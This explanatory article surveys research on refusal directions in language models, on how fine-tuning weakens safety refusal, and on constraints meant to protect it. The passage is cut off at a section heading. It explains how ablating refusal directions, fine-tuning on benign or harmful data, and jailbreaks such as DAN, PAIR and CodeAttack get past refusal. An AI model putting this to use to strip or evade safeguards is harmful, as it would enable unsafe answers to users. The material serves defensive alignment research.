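# Protecting refusal directions during fine-tuning with activation constraints, alone and combined with weight constraints

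## What is a refusal direction, and why might fine-tuning disturb it?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is one that its developers have trained further to act as an assistant. Part of that training, called safety alignment, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Companies and individuals often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it again on their own data to improve it in an area such as medicine or mathematics. As a side effect, fine-tuning tends to weaken refusal, even when the new data has nothing to do with harm.

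Researchers have tried to prevent the loss in two main ways. An activation constraint limits how far the model's internal state can move during fine-tuning, often along a direction that interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained models) has tied to refusal. A weight constraint limits how the model's parameters can change. Some recent methods use both.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

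The weights, or parameters, of a model are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt and, within a prompt, from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which starts out representing the token alone. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

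x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Each token's running vector is called the residual stream. In its course notes, Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, later layers can still use what an early layer added.

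Most of the arithmetic inside a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) turns the input (1, 3) into (2×1 + 0×3, 1×1 + 1×3), or (2, 4). If fine-tuning lowers the first number of the second row from 1 to 0.5, the same input gives (2, 3.5). The next layer receives this changed vector, so its output will generally change too, even if its own weights stay the same. Fine-tuning edits only weights, but it is liable to change every activation downstream of an edited weight.

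### From two averages to a direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference-in-means method. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time, and average within each set. If μ is the mean for the harmful prompts and ν the mean for the harmless ones, then

r = μ − ν, and r̂ = r / ‖r‖

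where ‖r‖ is the length of r. Dividing by the length (normalising) leaves a vector of length 1 that records only a direction.

In a two-dimensional example, two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), and two harmless prompts produce (2, 0) and (4, −2). The means are (6, 3) and (3, −1), so r = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the normalised direction is (0.6, 0.8). An activation's projection measures how far it lies along this direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The harmful activations have projections of 0.6×5 + 0.8×2 = 4.6 and 0.6×7 + 0.8×4 = 7.4, and the harmless ones have projections of 1.2 and 0.8. The average projections are 6 and 1, and the gap between them is 5, the length of r. Many activation constraints work by keeping projections near their original values.

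A real model has one such vector for every layer and token position, and papers differ in which of them they call "the refusal direction". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a set of candidates and kept the one that, in validation tests, had the most effect on refusal with the least effect on other behaviour. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), who built one of the fine-tuning methods based on this work in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use the last token of the prompt and keep a direction for each layer, without such tests.

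The formula also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refusals with compliant answers. A well-aligned model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the two comparisons are nearly the same. But this overlap doesn't show whether the direction plays any part in producing the refusal.

### What happens when researchers remove or add the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested this by intervening on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, chose among them using 32 of each, and kept both sets separate from the final evaluation prompts.

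In the first experiment, the researchers removed the component along the chosen direction from the models' activations and gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models refused nearly all of these requests without the intervention, but with it they refused fewer and produced unsafe answers. In the second experiment, the researchers added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

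Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. The two experiments are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they kept the prompts the same and changed only the model's internal state. However, they covered only fairly blunt requests and models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers describe the work as closer to an existence proof than to a study of how best to extract the direction. They also leave open what the direction represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only at a later step. Finding one sufficient direction also doesn't rule out others, and later studies have found several.

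### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model prompts paired with target answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change, training looks for the Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(answerᵢ | promptᵢ; θ + Δθ)

summed over the training examples. A target to which the model gives probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11. The sum contains no term for refusal unless the training data happens to include some. Any change to the weights that improves the target answers is as good as any other, whatever it does to the model's response to a request for malware.

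Full fine-tuning may change every weight. The common cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For an input x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix at rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the weight matrix. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than in full fine-tuning.

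LoRA restricts the weight change to a low-rank form, but this does not guarantee that refusal is protected. The term BAx is added directly to the layer's output, and even at rank 1 it can push activations along any one direction, including the refusal direction.

### How the papers measure lost refusal

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse:

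ASR = harmful prompts judged successful / all harmful prompts tested

An attack's measured success rate depends on how the model's answers are judged. Du and colleagues count an attack as failed if the answer contains any of a list of stock harmless phrases, and as successful otherwise. This rule is repeatable and takes little compute, but it counts gibberish and unfamiliar wordings of a refusal as successful attacks. Fine-tuning can produce both, because it changes a model's style and may damage its competence. Other researchers ask a second language model whether the answer is unsafe. Arditi and colleagues matched phrases to detect refusals and used a safety classifier to detect harmful content.

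The term "harmfulness score" refers to two different scales. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the score is the average rating. Du and colleagues use the same scale. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes combined weight and activation constraints, uses the term for the percentage of answers that a moderation classifier flags as unsafe.

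An average harmfulness score and an attack success rate (ASR) can't be converted into each other. A model that scores 1 on five answers and 5 on another five averages 3.0, the same as a model that scores 3 on all ten, but only the first gives fully harmful answers. Qi and colleagues therefore also report a harmfulness rate, the share of answers that score 5. This is stricter than most versions of ASR because it doesn't count answers that are only somewhat harmful.

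### Benign and harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is called harmful if its data contains compliant answers to harmful requests, and benign if it doesn't. Qi and colleagues studied both kinds in 2023, on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama and from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was surprising that so few examples were enough, though perhaps not that a model trained to comply with some harmful requests would comply with others.

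More surprisingly, harmfulness also rose in every case when the researchers trained the same two models for a single pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They also wrote ten dialogues that contained nothing harmful but were meant to make the model obedient. Training on these undid refusal almost as thoroughly as training on the openly harmful data. Filtering the training data cannot fully prevent such attacks, because the dataset's content is benign.

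Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) still found the effect three years later, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca and tested them on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, with a GPT model as judge. The table sets their figures beside earlier ones. Its rows use different measures and test prompts, so readers can compare before with after within a row, but not the size of the rise across studies.

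| Study | Model and method | Benign data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, full | Alpaca | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's service | Alpaca | Harmfulness rate | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat, LoRA | Reasoning problems and Alpaca | ASR, by rule | 6.1% | 61.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, full | 100 Alpaca examples | ASR, by model | 6.2% | 75.4% |
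| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 100 Alpaca examples | ASR, by model | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 5,000 Alpaca examples | ASR, by model | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, full | 100 Alpaca examples | ASR, by model | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 5,000 Alpaca examples | ASR, by model | 7.3% | 9.1% |

The training settings explain part of the spread. Qi and colleagues followed the official recipe for Llama 2 and found that a higher learning rate (larger steps at each update) and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Guo and colleagues used both a higher rate and smaller batches. Some of their models also lost general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the fully fine-tuned Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is close to guessing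 among four options. The rise in ASR is harder to attribute to general damage in the LoRA run on 5,000 examples, where ASR rose about sevenfold but the MMLU score fell only to 65.3%. Qwen hardly changed under LoRA, so the effect is common but not uniform.

Other work from 2026 supports the main point. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although harmful data did more damage. Peng and colleagues' classifier flagged 52% of a Llama-2-7B chat model's answers after plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, but they give no score from before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much safety the model lost. All these open models are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile.

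How much worse harmful data is than benign data depends on the test. Du and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a benign mixture and another on the same mixture plus 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. On a 1-to-5 scale, the average harmfulness score was 1.20 before fine-tuning, 3.33 after benign fine-tuning, and only 3.76 with the harmful examples added. But four of the six test sets wrap the request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusal, and the benign model already did badly on those. On the plain requests of AdvBench, the benign model scored 2.02 and the model trained with harmful examples scored 3.42.

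### Why the direction might move

Fine-tuning can turn a refusal direction, or it can shrink the gap between harmful and harmless prompts without turning the direction. In the earlier example, suppose that training shifts the mean activation for harmful prompts from (6, 3) to (6, 0) and leaves the harmless mean at (3, −1). The difference is now (3, 1), which is about 35 degrees away from the old direction, and the gap measured along the old direction has shrunk from 5 to 2.6. Now suppose that the harmful mean moves to (4.2, 0.6) instead. The difference is then (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way as before, but the gap has shrunk to 2, so the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts are much closer together. Du and colleagues have measured turning, as in the first case, in three chat models.

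Researchers disagree about why benign data causes such shifts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals from earlier work: that alignment mainly affects the first few words of an answer, that it sits in a small share of the weights, or that some benign data is too similar to the alignment data. Another proposal is that the shifts come from a minority of examples whose gradients (the weight changes they produce in training) resemble those of harmful data. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that least resembled harmful data. Its ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so examples that resemble harmful data raise the ASR further but aren't necessary for it to rise.

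Their own explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm largely in place and changes what the late layers do with it. They took a Llama model with extra refusal training, fine-tuned it on 100 benign examples, and decoded its activations at each layer as if that layer were the last. The scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher. They also replaced the activation after the final layer with that of the original model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly any computation remains after the final layer, so the replacement carries over most of the original model's answer. The repair result supports the explanation better, since ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0%, which would be odd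 if the model had to relearn from scratch what a harmful request is. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take speech as input, where fine-tuning preserved the detection of harm but not refusal.

On this account, a fine-tuned model's activations could still differ clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, leaving a recognisable refusal direction, even though the model complied with harmful requests. A constraint that only held the direction in place would then protect something that fine-tuning had not destroyed.

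## How much of refusal do the identified directions carry?

An activation constraint can protect only the directions researchers have identified. Many of these methods start from the single direction that Arditi and colleagues used to switch refusal off and on. If refusal also depends on other directions, fine-tuning can move activations along those while the penalty on the known direction stays near zero.

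### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They began with what such a direction should do. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones. They wrote these requirements as a loss with three weighted terms:

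L = λ₁ · CE(harmful answer, with r removed) + λ₂ · CE(refusal of a harmless prompt, with r added) + λ₃ · KL(answers to harmless prompts with and without r removed)

Cross-entropy (CE) is low when the model gives the target text a high probability, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. The vector r starts out random, and gradient descent adjusts only r while the model's weights stay frozen.

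On JailbreakBench, removing the optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the usual difference-in-means direction, and subtracting them suppressed it better on average. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered seven models' scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the optimised directions, the drop was 40% smaller on average.

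The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They optimised several orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) vectors b₁ to b_N so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

would also satisfy the requirements. These combinations form a cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive or zero, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). A negative coefficient would push against refusal along one of the axes. At each step the algorithm computes the loss for the axes and for random directions between them, updates the axes, and makes them perpendicular again.

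Wollschläger and colleagues tested each finished cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing each in turn. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the researchers added dimensions, particularly in the smaller Qwen models, and Gemma-2-2B did badly beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore not a count of equally important directions, and more structure may exist, since the researchers can't rule out other regions that their search missed.

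### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If two directions r and v are orthogonal, removing v from an activation leaves its projection on r unchanged at that layer but can change it at later layers, so the two directions do not necessarily act independently. Suppose an activation has coordinates (2, 3), with v along the first axis and r along the second, and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. Without the removal, the next layer produces (2, 5), and the projection on r is 5. Removing v changes the activation to (0, 3), which the next layer leaves as (0, 3), so the projection on r is 3.

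Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn while tracking the other. Removing either direction weakened the other's presence in the activations of the later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. (Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it ranges from −1 to 1.) They then searched for directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other by adding violations of this condition to the loss.

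Several independent directions each suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, although later ones were weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions at once kept raising the attack success rate, which exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction once four were removed. Removing difference-in-means directions taken from several layers did not produce a similar gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal.

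An optimiser could find ways to break refusal that ordinary inputs never trigger. To check for this, the researchers searched for strings of text that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to harmful prompts. The strings weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, close to the rate from removing the direction itself. The search also rewarded compliant answers directly, so the result shows that text can weaken the direction, but not that weakening it caused all the compliance.

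The independent directions are a problem for a fine-tuning constraint because, by construction, removing one barely changes how strongly the difference-in-means direction appears. A penalty on changes to the difference-in-means direction would therefore barely increase. Fine-tuning may never remove an independent direction completely, but the penalty would not stop it from weakening one.

### The level of an activation matters as well as the direction

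Removing a direction sets every activation's projection along it to zero, which assumes that refusal is absent at zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that activations often lie far from zero and that harmless prompts have their own typical level. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless mean ν = (3, −1) had a projection of 1 and the harmful mean had a projection of 6. Removing the direction moves both to 0, which is below the typical level for harmless prompts.

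An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Marshall and colleagues use the harmless mean to set that constant, so the refusal level of an activation x becomes

α = (r̂·x − r̂·ν) / ‖r‖

In the example this is (projection − 1) / 5, which gives 0 for the harmless mean and 1 for the harmful mean. To set the level to a chosen α, they replace x with

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·ν)r̂ + αr

The first subtraction removes the old projection, the next term restores the harmless level, and the last adds the desired amount of refusal. For the harmful activation (7, 4), plain removal gives (2.56, −1.92), while the corrected edit gives (3.16, −1.12) with α = 0 and (6.16, 2.88) with α = 1.

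Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten open models. It controlled refusal more consistently than simply adding r, whose effect depends on the prompt. The benefit of the correction was clearest in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Plain removal made it produce nonsense, while the corrected edit with α = 0 produced a coherent, compliant answer. Control was still imperfect in Llama 3 8B, where harmful and harmless prompts led to nearly the same refusal rates only when the researchers overshot, with α at −0.5 or 1.5. They suggest that the extracted vector may be flawed or that removal may not erase everything. The second explanation would fit with there being further refusal directions.

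A constraint that penalizes the change in an activation's projection doesn't need to correct for the constant, because the constant cancels when one subtracts the old projection from the new. But a method that compares only the difference between the harmful and harmless means before and after fine-tuning can miss a shift that moves both means equally. Suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful mean from (6, 3) to (3, −1) and the harmless mean from (3, −1) to (0, −5). The difference is still (3, 4), but the harmful mean is now where the harmless mean used to be. If the later layers haven't adjusted, the model may well answer harmful prompts.

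### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that recognising harm and refusing are most visible at different tokens. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after the user's request. Removing these tokens reduced refusal of harmful AdvBench requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama2-chat-7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama3-instruct-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-instruct-7B. The refusal seems to form partly while the model processes the template.

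The researchers then examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether each request's activation was closer to the mean for refused harmful requests or the mean for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's request, activations mostly grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama2 this pattern appeared only in later layers.

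Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the directions by intervention. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. To harmless requests, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The two directions should have opposite effects on the answer, since a model that represents the request as harmful should answer yes, while a model pushed towards refusal should answer no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to produce "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction still produced "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, at least in these three models.

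In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to the answer tokens and studied three jailbreaks. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Request | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN (asks the model to play a persona) | High | Low | High |
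| PAIR (rewords the request) | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | Near that of harmless prompts | Near that of harmless prompts | Moderate |

Chua and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction in the prompt, but in their own results, PAIR prompts activated that direction and the model still complied. The two directions are cleanly separated in Llama and Gemma, but the paper's accounts of Qwen conflict. One appendix gives cosine similarities of 0.05 to 0.17 over most layers, which is nearly perpendicular, while another groups Qwen with Mistral as the models with the most entangled prompt directions.

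HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is also the name of their training method, which uses LoRA to make both signals appear together on harmful inputs. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions, the loss for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target margin. With m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. On harmless prompts a matching loss penalises any positive value of either signal. The method applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, trains explicit refusals, and adds a KL term that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original. The two halves of the loss are separate, so the coupling is indirect. It comes from training both signals on the same inputs and recomputing the directions every 200 steps.

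The average harmfulness score across four jailbreaks fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper calls this score ASR, but its appendix defines it as a 1-to-5 rating rescaled to 0–1, so Llama's average fell from about 2.7 to 1.4 on the original scale. Wrongful refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama. CodeAttack remained the hardest to stop, which Chua and colleagues attribute to its weak harmfulness signal, since the loss can amplify only an existing signal.

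The coupling terms do contribute. Adding prompt coupling to refusal training and the KL term lowered Llama's average on three of the attacks from 0.233 to 0.120. Coupling the answer tokens too left the average at 0.120 but slightly reduced wrongful refusals. No variant dropped only the harmfulness half of the loss, so the experiments don't show how much the harmfulness direction adds.

### What if a constraint holds only the refusal part fixed?

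Constraints that use the last token of the prompt, such as Du and colleagues', act where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly encode refusal. This is the right place to act if fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but stops that recognition from leading to refusal. The available evidence mostly suggests that it does. Zhao and colleagues report that even training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement of harmfulness, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' account of benign fine-tuning.

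The constraint is weaker if fine-tuning also stops the model from recognising harmful requests. The penalty still pushes the model to produce its original refusal signal on the calibration prompts, but a new request that it no longer recognises as harmful may not trigger that signal. Another risk is that the model complies despite the signal, as a strong refusal signal in the prompt did not guarantee a refusal under PAIR. PAIR rewords prompts rather than changing weights, so this result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often fine-tuning causes it.

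Training the two directions together beforehand isn't enough to protect them. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist jailbreaks, and when they fine-tuned the protected Llama model on harmful examples, about 160 were enough to return it to its original behaviour. Ordinary refusal training failed about as quickly. Circuit Breakers, which disrupts harmful activations more broadly, kept some of its effect until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues think HARC is easy to undo because it changes such a small part of the activation space. They did not test keeping a constraint on the two directions active during the new fine-tuning.

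### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Refusal might also share its directions with unrelated abilities, in which case protecting refusal would restrict those abilities too. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the difference.

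They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change along the top alignment directions. As controls, they used randomly chosen alignment directions and directions from a random matrix. The table gives the results for half of the directions. Accuracy is on GSM8K after mathematics training, and harmfulness is the average score from 1 to 5 on AdvBench after harmful training.

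| Part of the weight change kept | Llama-2 7B accuracy | Llama-2 7B harmfulness | Qwen-2.5 7B accuracy | Qwen-2.5 7B harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Top alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 | 76% | 1.66 |
| Random alignment directions | 25% | 2.09 | 74% | 1.53 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 | 75% | 1.48 |
| All (ordinary fine-tuning) | 30% | 3.41 | 81% | 2.12 |

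Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are generally influential rather than specific to safety, because they strengthened both useful and harmful learning. But the two effects weren't equal in Llama-2 7B, where the top directions retained about half of the rise in harmfulness and random directions retained a quarter or less, while accuracy differed by one point.

In a second test, the researchers trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the weight change along the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed the part along random directions. If the top directions formed a safety subspace, removing them should have reduced harmfulness while preserving accuracy.

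They also compared weight changes directly, with a measure called mode subspace overlap. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the numerator sums the squared entries of the matrix. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, whereas two random planes in a 100-dimensional space would average 0.02. If alignment and harmful training acted on a common safety subspace in opposite ways, their weight changes should overlap most. In none of the models, at any layer, did that pair have the largest overlap.

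Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations at the last generated token, using 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Every pair of sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics set. The researchers take this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace in activation space.

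This activation test is much weaker evidence against refusal directions than the paper's title suggests. Overlap compares the subspaces that two sets of activations span, not where the activations lie within them. Activations from harmful and harmless prompts could span the same 100 dimensions and score 1, even if the harmful prompts had projections near 6 along one of those dimensions and the harmless prompts had projections near 1. A threshold on that projection would then separate them perfectly. The test also didn't remove or add any direction, so it can't show whether one causes refusal.

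Ponkshe and colleagues accept much of this in an appendix. They say their results are compatible with the existence of directions that strongly affect refusal in a given model, a property they call "local linear controllability". They dispute the stronger claim that a stable, low-dimensional subspace encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting other abilities.

Protecting a direction requires only that it has a causal effect on refusal in the model at hand, even if it also serves other purposes. The TruthfulQA losses suggest that the usual refusal direction does. This sharing affects how much a constraint interferes with learning, because interference occurs whenever the new task requires moving activations along the protected direction. The weight-space results are a bigger problem for methods that try to filter harm out of a weight change and expect to keep everything useful.

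### Different training objectives produce different directions

Ponkshe and colleagues also doubt that a direction found in one version of a model will hold for another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. It compares three ways of training each base model: supervised fine-tuning on answers, supervised fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. Training on reasoning gave the most distinctive result, spreading the refusal signal across the layers instead of concentrating it in a few.

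The differences are moderate where the study gives figures. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers (angles of about 37 and 44 degrees). Some of this difference is noise, since recomputing one model's direction from resampled prompts gave similarities of roughly 0.9. These models were also fine-tuned separately from a common base, so the angles between them don't measure how far a direction moves when an aligned model is fine-tuned further. Still, anyone applying a constraint should extract the direction from the exact model they are about to fine-tune, because a sibling model's direction may differ.

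## Does the refusal direction drift, and does holding it still preserve refusal?

In September 2025, Du and colleagues measured how far an aligned model's refusal direction moves during fine-tuning, then tried to prevent this movement with a penalty called ProCon (projection constraint).

### How far the direction moves

The researchers compute a direction r₀ from the original model by difference-in-means, repeat the calculation on the partly fine-tuned model to get r_t, and take the cosine of the angle between the two at each layer:

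cos θ = (r₀ · r_t) / (‖r₀‖ ‖r_t‖)

A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't turned, and 0 means it is now perpendicular to the original. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction that turned from (3, 4) to (3, 1) has a cosine of (9 + 4) / (5 × 3.16), or 0.82. The direction that shrank to (1.2, 1.6) has a cosine of 1, so the cosine detects turning but not a narrowing gap.

Du and colleagues tracked the cosine in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained each model with LoRA for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems from UltraInteract mixed with 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. In all three models the direction turned steadily away from its starting point, most sharply in the first epoch and only a little over the last five. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers and still strong in the late ones. The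 researchers think the early jump happens because the training loss is highest at the start, which makes the weight updates large.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found the same kind of drift in a different setting. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three harmless tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions) and measured the refusal direction at one middle layer. Averaged over three task orders, the cosine between the original and final directions was 0.74 in Mistral (about 42 degrees) and 0.89 in Llama (about 27 degrees). The gap between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts also shrank, by 28% in Mistral and 12% in Llama.

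A cosine slightly below 1 between the directions before and after fine-tuning may be noise. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), directions computed from small random subsets of prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction computed from nearly 20,000 examples, and the lowest was 0.90. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports lower similarities, of 0.7 to 0.8, between resampled directions in the early and middle layers of its trained Qwen3-8B models. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, should cancel part of this noise. Mistral's cosine of 0.74 probably reflects real drift, but a cosine of 0.95 alone would be weak evidence of drift.

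### The projection penalty

ProCon starts by running the original model over the training data. At every layer, and for every token of every target answer, it records the activation's projection on the original refusal direction:

z₀ = r̂ · x₀

During training it computes the projection again from the current activation, z_t = r̂ · x_t, with the same r̂ as before. The penalty for one training example is the total change:

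L_ProCon = Σ over layers Σ over answer tokens |z_t − z₀|

The penalty is averaged over the training examples and joins the ordinary loss with a weight α:

L = L_CE + α · L_ProCon

With the earlier direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an answer token whose activation starts at (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2. Suppose a weight update would move the activation to (1, 0.5), where the projection is 1, and raise the probability of the correct next token from 0.5 to 0.9. The better prediction would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.59, and the move would add a penalty of α × 1. If this were the only layer and token, the update would lower the total loss at α = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.1, and raise it at α = 2, where the penalty is 2.

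Moving an activation perpendicular to r̂ adds no penalty at any α. For example, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an activation that moves from (2, 1) to (6, −2) travels a distance of 5, but its projection onto r̂ stays at 0.6×6 − 0.8×2 = 2. The method's main attraction is that the model can use every direction perpendicular to r̂ to learn the new task.

The formula also leaves out the last token of the prompt. Du and colleagues extract the direction there, but they sum the penalty only over the tokens of the answer. The model predicts the first token of the answer from the activation at that position, and Zhao and colleagues found refusal most visible there. ProCon protects the position only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share.

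### How can a penalty on harmless data protect refusal?

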